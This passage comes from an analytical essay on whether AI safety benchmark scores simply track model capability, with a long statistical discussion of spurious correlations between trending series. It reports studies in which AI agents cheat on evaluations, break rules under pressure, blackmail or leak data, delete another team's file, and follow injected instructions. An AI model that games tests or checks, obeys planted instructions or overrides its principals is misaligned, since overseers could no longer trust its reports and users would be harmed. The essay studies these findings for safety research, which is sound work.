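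Tests of agents can also mistake incompetence for safety, because a model has to be able to use its tools before it can misuse them. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the eighteen models tested on it, Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest and was among the least capable. On InjecAgent, the same model gave valid outputs for only 116 of 300 items. Its robustness was 32% on those items, but it would be 74% across all 300 if invalid outputs counted as safe and 12% if they counted as successful attacks. More capable models tended to give more valid outputs (a correlation of 0.55), so the rule for counting invalid outputs affects how safety appears to relate to capability.

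Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, call the same problem "security by incompetence". They warn that as agents improve, tests in simplified settings may come to overstate their safety. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they reviewed, 24 report only safety and don't measure whether the agent can do useful work.

### Within and between developers

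A correlation across many developers' models mixes differences between stronger and weaker models from the same developer with differences between developers. If one company builds strong models and trains them thoroughly for safety, while another builds weak models and does little safety training, the pooled correlation will be positive even if capability makes no difference to safety within either company. This is why adamk thought the 2024 method made most sense among models with similar training.

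*Safety, or Just Capability?* gives separate correlations for the six developers with at least four models in the expanded panel:

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
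| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The average correlations are fairly close to zero because positive and negative correlations from different developers offset each other. More capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic did better on both tests, while more capable models from Google, Meta and Mistral did worse on both. Perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic have made their safety training keep pace with capability. With so few models, the pattern could also be luck. If safety and capability were unrelated, ranking four models by safety would still give exactly the same order as ranking them by capability, or exactly the reverse, one time in twelve.

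The differences between developers are easier to see. The researchers adjusted the safety ranks for capability. Among the seven developers with at least three models each, the developer accounted for 51% of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaks and 67% in jailbreak resistance, or 34% and 57% after a correction for the small groups. On a scale where 1 means no blackmail or leaks, three models with a capability composite of about 0.8 scored 0.99 (o3-mini), 0.70 (Grok 4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek-V3).

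These gaps count against the strongest claim, that capability explains all the variation in safety scores. Developers with similarly capable models get very different safety scores, so something else they do must matter. Safety training is the obvious candidate, but the data can't confirm it because developers also differ in their training data, mix of model sizes and skill at building agents. If the companies with safer models also build better agents, and exam questions don't measure that skill, capability still explains part of the gap.

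AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance also had a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models after accounting for capability. If both scores were only capability plus noise, little correlation should have remained. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the remaining correlation probably reflects differences in willingness to comply between equally capable models. Models that refuse everything don't seem to explain it, since AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation with refusing harmless requests. The size of the correlation is uncertain, because resampling the eight developers gave an interval of +0.17 to +0.97, and the interval could have included zero if two models without AgentHarm results had scored as very safe.

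### Whether safety tests agree with each other

If safety tests all rose with capability, they would rank models similarly. Two safety scores that each have a correlation of 0.8 with general capability, and nothing else in common, will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Even if the rest of their variation is perfectly negatively correlated, the correlation between the two scores can't fall below 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. We can therefore learn something about the link between safety scores and capability from studies that only compare safety scores with each other.

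Li and colleagues ran twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four tests: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which measures how often agents break ethical or legal rules under pressure to meet a target. They measured agreement between the tests using Kendall's W, which is 1 when every test ranks the models identically and averages about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. For the eleven models with complete data, W was 0.10. The average correlation between m rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so the four tests had an average correlation of −0.2. The twelve capability benchmarks in the 2024 study had an average correlation of 0.675.

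Grok 4.20's ranking differs most clearly between benchmarks. It did worst of the models on AgentHarm, where it received the maximum score for harmful completion on 74% of tasks, and worst on ODCV-Bench, where it misbehaved in 67% of runs. But it did best on AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded 40% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved least often on ODCV-Bench, in 12% of runs, but the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against it every time.

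The figure of 0.10 is weaker evidence than it appears, for two reasons. First, InjecAgent barely separated the eleven models, since ten resisted every attack and Grok 4.20 failed once in fifty. Second, the AgentDojo results are odd, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had attack success rates of 100% there but resisted every InjecAgent attack. Li and colleagues argue that these are highly capable agents that follow every instruction they find, and point out that AgentDojo's separate settings mostly rank the models alike. But a scoring error common to all the settings would also produce that agreement.

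The three broad benchmarks in the July audit also correlate poorly with one another (+0.30, +0.02 and −0.33), so it is unlikely that scores on all three rise strongly with capability. Some may still do so, and others may fall as capability increases. Li and colleagues did not calculate a correlation with capability, although they recommend reporting one for every new agent-safety benchmark.

### Advice, risk rankings and cheating

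*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 messages from fictional people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice, such as refugees without papers. Another model grades each answer from 1 to 5 on several scales. One results section is titled "Safety Does Not Follow Capability", but "capability" here means the user's ability to act on the advice, a sense taken from the economist Amartya Sen, not the model's general capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this scale (3.63 to 2.92) but slightly lower on safety (2.86 to 2.95).

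HearsayBench doesn't measure general capability separately. The nearest substitute is its comprehension score, which measures how well a model works out the person's situation. In the published scores, the rank correlation between comprehension and safety is about 0.85 across all fifteen models, but only about 0.04 among the eight with the highest comprehension. The weakest models give unsafe advice partly because they don't grasp the situation, and above a certain level better comprehension no longer seems to help. The test can therefore show a strong correlation or almost none, depending on how many weak models are included. A single model graded both comprehension and safety, which may also have raised the correlation across all fifteen models.

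Capability and safety rankings also match only loosely among frontier models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, introduced a Risk Index that averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover jailbreaks, dangerous biology questions, lying under pressure, overconfidence, and deceptive or harmful conduct in text games. Gemini 3 Pro led the centre's capability rankings but came ninth on the Risk Index. Claude Opus 4.5, second on average for capability, had the safest score, 33.6. The centre did not report a correlation between the rankings, and these two models are too few to establish one.

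The choice of tests also makes a close match with capability less likely, because two of the six are MACHIAVELLI and MASK, on which stronger models had done worse in the earlier studies. On the overconfidence test, by contrast, a more capable model can score better without sounding any less confident. The test uses very hard questions, and a model that always claims to be 90% sure is overconfident by 80 points if it gets 10% of them right, but by only 50 points if it gets 40% right.

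The widest spread among recent models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks tests 20 models as agents and measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a file that another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

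Such a gap between models of the same period suggests that developers' choices matter, but capability could still explain part of it. Cheating rates also vary among Google's own models, from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so they don't depend only on the developer. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, although Grok 4.7, a closed model, cheated more than they did, at 50.9%. Gray Swan's summary of the results doesn't report how they correlate with capability.

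The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did compare cheating with capability in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), which used a monitoring model to look for rule-breaking in cybersecurity tests. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and AISI saw no clear trend as capability rose. It concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, substantially affect cheating. However, AISI tested only five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. By the formula above, a test of five models can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.96 or more.

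## Why do unrelated rising series correlate?

The 2024 safetywashing study and the July 2026 audit mainly compare stronger models with weaker ones. Across successive generations, however, capability and safety scores both rise. Statisticians have known for a century that two rising series often correlate strongly even when they are unrelated.

### Church weddings and the death rate

In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, the British statistician Udny Yule (1926) compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period, and their correlation was 0.95. Yule thought the correlation meant nothing and would disappear if the records covered a much longer time, though he imagined an enthusiast attributing both declines to the progress of science.

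The usual significance test, however, indicates that the two series are related. If two quantities are unrelated, their correlations in samples of n pairs have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.147 for 46 years. A correlation of 0.95 is about six and a half times that, so by this test the odds against a chance result are many millions to one.

Yule traced the error to two of the test's assumptions: that each year's value is equally likely to come from any part of the data, and that it is independent of the previous year's value. Successive years don't meet these assumptions. The death rate was below its overall average in only one year of the first half of the period, and above it in only five years of the second half.

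He also showed how a short record can mislead. Two smooth waves, one running a quarter of a cycle behind the other, have zero correlation over a full cycle. Over a short stretch, though, each wave is close to a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 if the lines slope the same way and −1 if they slope in opposite directions. Almost every short stretch gives one of these extremes instead of the true value of zero.

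### Fixed trends and random walks

A series can drift upwards in two ways. It can follow a fixed trend, such as a gain of five points per generation, plus independent noise at each point. It can also be a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. One upward step then raises every later value, because the series has no fixed line to return to.

A fixed trend breaks the first of the test's assumptions. In a rising series, early values come from a distribution with a lower mean than late values, and the correlation between two such series mostly reflects their trends. *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* (Johansen, 2007) shows that as two series with fixed trends get longer, their correlation approaches +1 if the trends run in the same direction and −1 if they run in opposite directions, regardless of how the noise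 in the two series is related.

A random walk breaks the second assumption, because neighbouring values are close together. Even if its steps average zero, a short stretch usually looks like a trend. Yule calculated that in a stretch of ten values, if the first is one unit above the stretch's mean, the last will on average be 0.58 units below that mean, compared with 0.11 if the values were independent. Two unrelated walks therefore correlate positively when they happen to trend in the same direction and negatively when they trend in opposite directions.

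Yule tested this by hand, making up series from shuffled playing cards and numbered counters. For each kind of series he calculated 600 correlations between unrelated samples of ten values:

| Kind of series | Correlations beyond ±0.7 | Correlations beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 21% | 3% |
| Smoother series, in which one rise tends to follow another | 70% | 37% |

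He concluded that random walks only make correlations much less reliable, whereas the smoother series tend to make them misleading. Model generations may well resemble the smoother series, since a developer whose last model was a clear improvement will probably improve on it again.

One can produce such a series by taking a running total. The econometrician David Hendry once showed that cumulative rainfall explained British inflation better than money did. He recalls in a panel discussion, published as *Unit Roots and Cointegration* (Ericsson and Martinez, 2026), that the example reached the newspapers and was mentioned in Parliament.

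### Why more data makes the test worse

Economists kept fitting such series to one another for decades. In *Spurious regressions in econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) measured how often this produces a false relationship. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and fitted a straight line predicting one walk from the other. They divided the line's slope by its standard error. The ordinary test treats two series as related if this ratio is above about 2 or below about -2, which should happen for only 5% of unrelated pairs. It happened for about three-quarters of them. Ignoring sign, the ratio averaged 4.5, while the theory behind the test implies 0.8, so they estimated that the threshold should have been 11.2 instead of 2.

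Adding explanatory variables made false links more common. In a second set of simulations, Granger and Newbold found a false link 76% of the time with one unrelated random walk as the predictor and 96% of the time with five. An analyst who tries to explain safety scores by capability, compute, budget and staff numbers together could find a false link for the same reason.

Nor does a longer series help. The ratio in the test depends on the correlation r and the number of observations n:

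t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²)

When observations are independent and unrelated, r shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which cancels the growth of √(n − 2) and keeps t about the same size. The correlation between two random walks doesn't shrink. Longer walks make bigger and longer swings, so a plot of two 1,000-step walks, scaled to fit the same page, looks much like a plot of two 50-step walks. A correlation of 0.5 gives t = 4 with 50 observations and t = 18 with 1,000. *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics* (Phillips, 1986) proved the general result that t grows without limit as the series get longer. *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration* (Castle and Hendry, 2016) reports that with 1,000 observations, a test that should raise a false alarm 1% of the time does so 90% of the time.

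In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017) were the first to calculate the spread of these correlations mathematically. They found that in very long random walks the correlation has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. In their simulation with 10,000 steps per walk, the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. If the 10,000 observations had been independent, the range would have been about −0.02 to 0.02.

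These results concern the ordinary correlation, but studies of safety benchmarks mostly use Spearman's rank correlation. Ranking barely reduces the problem, even though it ignores the size of the swings. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, calculate a standard deviation of 0.47 for Spearman's correlation between such walks. With 2,000 observations, any rank correlation beyond ±0.044 is significant under the usual test, and about 94% of their simulations of independent walks exceeded that threshold. To bring the false-alarm rate down to 5%, the threshold would have to be about 0.81.

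A permutation test doesn't solve the problem either. It shuffles one series many times and checks how often the shuffled data correlate as strongly as the real data. But shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbouring values that makes unrelated series correlate. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) shows that such tests fail even with a measure of association that also detects curved relationships.

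### An example with ten generations

Fixed trends can be just as misleading over a single model family. Suppose a developer releases ten generations, numbered t = 1 to 10, whose scores follow two invented rules:

capability = 5t + noise (standard deviation 5)

safety = 2t + noise (standard deviation 3)

The noise in capability is independent of the noise in safety, so a generation that is unusually capable for its place in the sequence is no more likely than any other to be unusually safe.

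The numbers 1 to 10 have a variance of (10² − 1)/12 = 8.25. The trend in capability contributes 5² × 8.25 = 206.25 to the variance of the capability scores, and the noise adds 25, which makes 231.25. For safety the total is 2² × 8.25 + 9 = 42. The noises contribute nothing to the covariance, so it comes entirely from the trends and equals 5 × 2 × 8.25 = 82.5. The resulting correlation is

82.5/√(231.25 × 42) ≈ 0.84.

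By the ordinary significance test, ten unrelated pairs would give a correlation this strong less than one time in 300. The correlation would vary from one set of ten models to another because the noise would differ. It also depends on the number of generations. The same rules give 0.56 over five generations and 0.95 over twenty, although the relation between safety and capability is the same. If safety fell by two points per generation instead of rising, the correlation over ten generations would be −0.84.

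The correlation is also a poor guide to the noise, which is how far each generation's scores depart from the general rise. If the noise in the two scores were perfectly opposed, so that every model above trend on capability fell below trend on safety by a matching amount, the correlation would still be 0.68. A reader who saw only that figure would probably conclude that capability and safety go together.

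### No link, a common cause or a direct effect

At least three different histories could lie behind a chart on which both scores rise.

In the first case, the two series rise for unrelated reasons. The philosopher Elliott Sober's standard example, which San Pedro discusses in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices and the Principle of the Common Cause*, is that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen over the centuries. Sober used it against the principle that when two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they share a cause. The economist Kevin Hoover replied that the two series aren't truly correlated. According to Johansen, Hoover argued that Sober had relied on a correlation calculated from trending data, and that such a correlation doesn't show that the underlying quantities depend on each other.

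In the second history, the two scores share a cause, such as scale. A larger training set might teach a model more facts and show it more examples of people turning down dangerous requests.

Yule could not regard time itself as a cause shared by all rising series. He took calling time a cause to imply that a third quantity changes over time and drives both series, and he didn't believe there was one for the weddings and the death rate.

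In the third history, capability raises the safety score directly, as when a better reader spots more of the disguised requests.

"Spurious" has two meanings for correlations like these. Ernst and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it comes from a third series and "volatile" when it arises without any link. Granger and Newbold used "spurious" for correlations between unrelated random walks, and many economists have followed them, so the term now often means that two trending series correlate without any link. In that usage, a correlation due to a shared cause is called confounding.

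The histories differ in what would happen if the developer did something new:

| What lies behind the two rises | Safety score after training a larger model | Safety score after raising capability without more scale |
|---|---|---|
| No link | unchanged | unchanged |
| Scale raises both | higher | unchanged |
| Capability raises safety | higher | higher |

The scores of ten existing models aren't enough to answer these questions. If scale goes up by one equal step per generation, the first two histories can produce exactly the same numbers as the rules in the example, and the third comes close. If each point of capability adds 0.4 points of safety, a rise of five points per generation still raises safety by two. With the remaining noise adjusted to keep the total at 3, the correlation is 0.94 instead of 0.84. With only ten models, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

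In practice, scale doesn't grow in equal steps. An unusually big jump in scale might push both scores above their trends at once, and the deviations from trend would then contain some information that the trends don't. That information would help distinguish the first history from the other two, but not the second from the third.

### Two opposite claims from the same chart

These results apply to developers' critics as well as to developers. A company may say that its models are safer because its safety work has grown. A critic might answer that capability also grew and correlates with the safety scores at 0.84, so the apparent safety is only capability. Both would be inferring a cause from the fact that two measures rose over the same period.

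Add a measure of safety work to the example, such as the number of people on the safety team, in some convenient unit. Let it rise by 3 per generation, with independent noise whose standard deviation is also 3. Its correlation with the safety scores is

(3 × 2 × 8.25)/√(83.25 × 42) ≈ 0.84,

exactly the same as for capability. This is no coincidence, because how strongly a trending series correlates with another depends on how steep its trend is compared with its noise, and the ratio is 1 to 1 in both cases. The generation number does better than either. It has no noise at all, so it correlates with safety at 0.89, though nobody would say that a higher version number makes a model safer.

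The company and the critic can therefore each draw a chart with a correlation of 0.84. In the invented data, both would be wrong about what their chart proves, because the rules don't link safety to either capability or safety work. Actual safety scores could depend on one, both or neither, and the charts would look much the same. Comparing the two correlations doesn't settle the argument either. Capability would have the higher correlation if its measure were less noisy, and a team's efforts are harder to measure than a model's exam results.

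The same caution applies to a safety score that falls. Suppose each point of capability adds 0.4 points of safety, but attackers' new methods take away four points per generation. The safety score then falls by a net two points per generation. With the same amounts of noise as before, its correlation with capability is about −0.74. Someone looking at the chart might conclude that capability makes models less safe, although its effect in this case is positive.

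However, a correlation between two trending series doesn't show that they are unrelated. Yule could dismiss his 0.95 correlation between church weddings and deaths because he found it absurd that the two might be related, even indirectly. But there are good reasons to think that capability helps on some safety tests and safety training helps on others. These reasons come from knowing how a test or a training method works, and they don't depend on the correlation.

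A shared trend can also be useful for description. Phillips later argued in *Spurious Regression Unmasked* that fitting one trending series to another can be valid even when they are statistically independent. This may be read to mean that one rising line can describe another quite well. While both trends last, next year's capability scores might even give a decent forecast of next year's safety scores. But they would not show what would happen to safety if a developer stopped its safety work and continued to raise capability.

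### How model generations differ from economic series

The classic results are about long records of a single system, mostly an economy. Benchmark scores from AI models fit that description only partly, and some of the differences make spurious correlation more of a concern while others make it less of one.

The results of Phillips and of Ernst and colleagues describe what happens as series become very long, while a model family may have fewer than ten generations. Yule's samples of ten values are closer to that length, and they were enough to produce large correlations between unrelated series. The bigger problem is that ten values are too few to identify the kind of series. Ten safety scores that rise unevenly could be a fixed trend with noise or a random walk with upward drift, and the two require different corrections. Yule thought that most statistical series of his day were far too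 short to measure how later values depend on earlier ones. Few covered even a century, and he used 300 years of European wheat prices for his own detailed analysis.

Models are also released at irregular intervals, whereas economic statistics usually arrive every month, quarter or year. In a random walk that moves at a steady pace, the variance of a step is proportional to the time it covers, so a nine-month step has three times the variance of a three-month step. Counting in generations treats both as one step. Using months instead avoids this problem, but a model may be released long after its training, and safety work can continue in between.

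In an economy, this year's prices start from last year's, so a shock can last for decades. A developer, however, may train each model from scratch, so a flaw in one need not appear in the next. If every generation were trained entirely afresh, its deviations from the trend would be independent, and the random walk would be the wrong comparison. The problem in the ten-generation example would remain, because it needs only a trend. In practice, developers reuse data, methods, code and staff, so some of one generation's strengths and flaws probably persist in the next. Model scores are therefore likely to fall somewhere between a random walk and a trend with independent deviations.

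Scores on a fixed benchmark have a ceiling, unlike prices or national income. A refusal rate can't rise above 100%, so it can't follow a straight line or a random walk for ever. But the ordinary significance test can still mislead. Granger, Hyung and Jeon found false links between series that always return to a stable mean, as long as neighbouring values resemble each other, and longer series didn't solve the problem (*Spurious regressions with stationary series*).

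A formula in Granger and Newbold's paper helps to explain why. Take two independent series that each carry over a share φ of their last value, measured from the mean, and add fresh noise. The variance of their correlation is approximately

(1/n) × (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²).

The ordinary test accounts for only the first factor. At φ = 0.9, the second factor makes the variance about 9.5 times as large, so correlations are typically three times as large as the test assumes. More data makes these correlations smaller, but the test's threshold falls at the same rate, so about half of unrelated pairs still appear to be linked.

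Developers' choices about what to release also make a positive correlation more likely. Nonsense correlations between random walks with no upward trend are negative as often as positive. But companies seldom launch a flagship model that is less capable than the last one, and they have reason to hold back a model that does badly on their own safety tests. Capability and safety scores therefore both tend to rise, which makes a positive correlation even less surprising than the theory of random walks would suggest.

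Separate models are easier to test and alter than an economy. Nobody can go back to Victorian Britain and move weddings out of churches to test whether that lowers the death rate. But a researcher can give a new safety test to an old model if its developer still makes it available, and a developer can train two versions of the same model with different amounts of safety work.

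## What is left when the time trend is removed?

Statisticians have two standard ways to remove a shared trend. Detrending means fitting a straight line to each score against release date, subtracting it, and comparing the residuals that remain. This tests whether models that are unusually capable for their release date also tend to be unusually safe for it. Differencing means replacing each score with its change from the previous generation and comparing the changes, which shows whether unusually large increases in capability tend to come with unusually large increases in safety.

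In the previous section's example of ten invented generations, capability rose by 5 points per generation and safety by 2, and the two had a correlation of 0.84 although nothing linked them. Subtracting both trends leaves only the independent noise, so the expected correlation falls to zero. In the version where each point of capability added 0.4 points of safety, detrending lowers the correlation only from 0.94 to 0.67, because capability's noise contributes a standard deviation of 0.4 × 5 = 2 to safety's total noise of 3. With only ten models, though, the 95% interval around 0.67 runs from about 0 to 0.92.

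With differencing, one has to compare each change with the average change, because a rise in both scores at all nine steps would only show again that both series trend upwards. Single steps are also noisy. In the example, safety gains 2 points per generation on average, but each change includes the noise from two generations, so its standard deviation is 4.2 points. The safety score therefore falls in about one step out of three, even though the trend is constant.

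### Date as a variable in the regression

An analyst can also leave the scores as they are and add release date to the equation:

safety score = a + b × capability + d × date + error

Some economists in the 1920s thought including date in the regression was better than detrending, because it seemed to preserve long-run relations that detrending destroys. In *Partial Time Regressions as Compared with Individual Trends*, Frisch and Waugh (1933) proved that the two methods always give the same b. Date can account for any linear trend in capability, so the regression estimates b only from the residual, the part of capability left after that trend is removed.

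Write x for capability, y for safety and t for date, each measured from its mean, and let Sxy be the sum of x × y over all models. Both methods then lead to

b = (Stt Sxy − Sxt Syt)/(Stt Sxx − Sxt²).

Frisch and Waugh checked this on seven made-up observations. In the raw data, y falls by 1.24 for each unit increase in x, and the correlation is −0.87. With the trends removed, y rises by 0.48 for each unit increase in x, regardless of the method, and the correlation is +0.50.

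Detrending the safety scores but not the capability scores makes the estimated slope too small. If capability has a correlation of 0.90 with date, the slope is only 1 − 0.90² = 19% of the correct value, and capability wrongly appears to matter very little.

### The partial correlation at a fixed date

The correlation between the two sets of residuals is the partial correlation at a fixed date. One can calculate it from three ordinary correlations, without fitting any lines:

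partial correlation = (r_cs − r_ct × r_st)/√((1 − r_ct²)(1 − r_st²))

Here r_cs is the correlation between capability and safety, r_ct is the correlation between capability and date, and r_st is the correlation between safety and date. The product r_ct × r_st is the correlation that capability and safety would have if they were related only because both tend to rise with date. The denominator adjusts for the smaller variation left in each score once the date trend is removed.

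Suppose that capability and safety have a correlation of 0.80, and capability and date 0.90. The second figure is realistic, since *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. If safety and date also have a correlation of 0.80, the result is

(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.80)/√(0.19 × 0.36) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31.

The result changes a great deal with the correlation between safety and date:

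| Correlation of safety with date | Correlation expected from date alone | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | −0.40 |

All three rows have the same raw correlation of 0.80. In the first, more capable models are nearly always safer than others of the same age. In the second they are only slightly safer, and in the third they tend to be less safe. A study that reports only the raw correlation therefore doesn't show whether capability matters at a given date, or in which direction. Publishing the other two correlations as well would take little extra work.

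The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish a partial correlation from zero. With 20 models, the 95% interval for a partial correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, so it would be compatible with no link. The interval for 0.93 runs from about 0.82 to 0.97.

Frisch and Waugh warned against judging such an analysis by how well the whole equation fits. In the middle row, capability and date together account for 67% of the variance in safety, but date alone accounts for 64%. A good fit mostly shows that the safety scores have a strong trend over time, which is already visible in a chart.

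### When each remedy fails

Detrending works when scores vary independently around a fixed line. A random walk has no such line, but detrending will fit one anyway. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) regressed trendless random walks on time. Time appeared to explain about 44% of the variance regardless of the length of the series, and the usual tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend.

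The residuals from such a fit are also misleading. Nelson and Kang reported in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981) that the residuals of a random walk swing in artificial cycles, the strongest of which lasts 0.83 times the length of the series, or about eight generations in a series of ten. Capability and safety would each show roughly one slow swing, and two such swings can easily line up, as Yule's waves did over short stretches. The 1983 paper confirms that pairs of detrended random walks still correlate spuriously.

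Differencing solves this problem because the changes in a random walk are independent steps. If the scores follow a fixed trend, differencing still gives a usable correlation but wastes information. A model that scores too high by chance produces a gain in one step and a loss in the next, and neither reflects progress.

Measurement error also affects changes more than levels. Suppose the true jumps in capability and safety match perfectly and have a standard deviation of 3 points, while each score has an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each change is the difference between two scores, so it contains two errors, with a combined variance of 2 × 2² = 8, against a true variance of 3² = 9. The observed correlation is then 9/17, or about 0.53, although the true correlation is 1. Differencing also misses delayed effects. If a developer's safety training falls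 behind in one generation and catches up in the next, the jumps in capability and safety don't coincide.

Ten scores are too few to tell which kind of series a model family follows, so it makes sense to report results with both remedies and to be wary of any that appear with only one.

### Capability benchmarks without the trend

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the time trend from capability benchmark scores. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date. The trend explained from 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance, and scores rose by 9 (MMLU) to 34 (MATH) points a year.

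After he subtracted the trends, all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive, with a mean of 0.71. The mean in the raw data was 0.82, but that covers eight benchmarks rather than these five. The first principal component's share of the variance among the five fell from 90% to 77%. A 90% share implies a mean correlation of about 0.87, so the fall in the mean for the same five benchmarks is somewhat larger than the drop from 0.82. On a set of four benchmarks with 22 models, the first component's share fell from 93% to 81%.

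Most of the correlation between capability benchmarks remained after the time trend was removed. It would have dropped to about zero if the benchmarks agreed only because newer models do better on everything. Models that did better in arithmetic than their release dates would predict usually did so in programming too (a correlation of 0.90), and to a lesser extent in graduate-level science (0.47). General capability therefore reflects more than release date, at least among these 19 models, and the remaining differences in capability can be compared with safety.

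Krakauer also calculated the first component's share separately for four periods, using the four-benchmark set:

| Period | Models | First component's share | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 0.72 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 |
| from September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 |

He interprets this as the rise and fall of a general factor. In his account, developers first took the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise in reasoning, code or tool use. If he is right, a single capability score describes recent models less well than older ones, and studies that rely on such a score will miss more about them.

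The samples are too small to establish this. Three models can differ in only two independent directions, so their first component must account for at least half the variance, whatever their scores. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period, which removes any real correlation, and the first component still reached 64% in one shuffle out of twenty. With only four models, shuffled scores would reach 64% more often, so the 64% in the last row is not evidence of a general factor or of its decline. He says the figures for the last period are only descriptive.

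Some of the fall in correlation has a simpler explanation. Models released within a few months of each other differ less in overall capability than models released years apart, and a narrower range of scores lowers correlations. Older tests such as GSM8K also had less room for improvement by late 2024.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) repeats the analysis on newer models, using twelve benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. Its main sample has 96 configurations, and one model can appear several times with different reasoning settings. Removing the date trend lowered the leading factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. These are shares of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, so they aren't directly comparable with Krakauer's figures. The 95% interval for the fall of 14.9 points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, which includes zero. When each model was counted only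 once, the share fell by 24.1 points, from 90.2%.

Newer models have better data, algorithms and training, so the time trend includes real progress. Zhu stresses that the adjustment doesn't treat it as noise.

### No matching study of safety scores

No published study seems to have removed the effect of release date from both safety and capability scores and then correlated what remains. *Safety, or Just Capability?* uses partial rank correlations, but to control for capability rather than release date.

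*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It measured how often 72 models committed safety violations when controlling a robot that attends to patients. Newer models tended to commit fewer violations, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between violation rate and release date. Among the open models, the trend remained after adjusting for model family and number of parameters. A model released one standard deviation later had a violation rate 0.13 lower (interval 0.085 to 0.176).

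But parameter count is a poor proxy for capability when comparing models from different years. A 2026 model is usually much more capable than a 2023 model of the same size, so the effect of date in this study still includes gains in capability.

When the robot study's scores are reversed so that higher means safer, the correlation between safety and date is 0.61. If capability and date had a correlation of 0.88 in the same panel, date alone would produce a correlation of 0.88 × 0.61 = 0.54 between capability and safety. A full study would therefore have to find a raw correlation above 0.54 to show that, among models of the same date, the more capable ones tend to be safer.

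That threshold varies by test, because some safety scores fall with time. *DeepSight* (2026), a set of tools for testing models, includes a test of how hard it is to induce a model to manipulate people. Several models released between May 2024 and January 2025 scored between 30% and 33%, while most from the middle and end of 2025 scored between 1% and 5%. On such a test, date alone would produce a negative correlation between capability and safety, so a raw correlation of zero would suggest that capability helps.

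### Ceilings, curves and units

Benchmark progress usually slows as scores approach 100%, but detrending with a straight line assumes that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

Suppose, with each model generation, a developer halves the rate of unsafe answers and cuts the rate of wrong answers by a third. The numbers contain no noise, and neither rate affects the other.

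| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score (%) | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 97.5 |
| Distance from straight trend | −6.5 | +4.5 | +5.5 | +1.5 | −5.0 |
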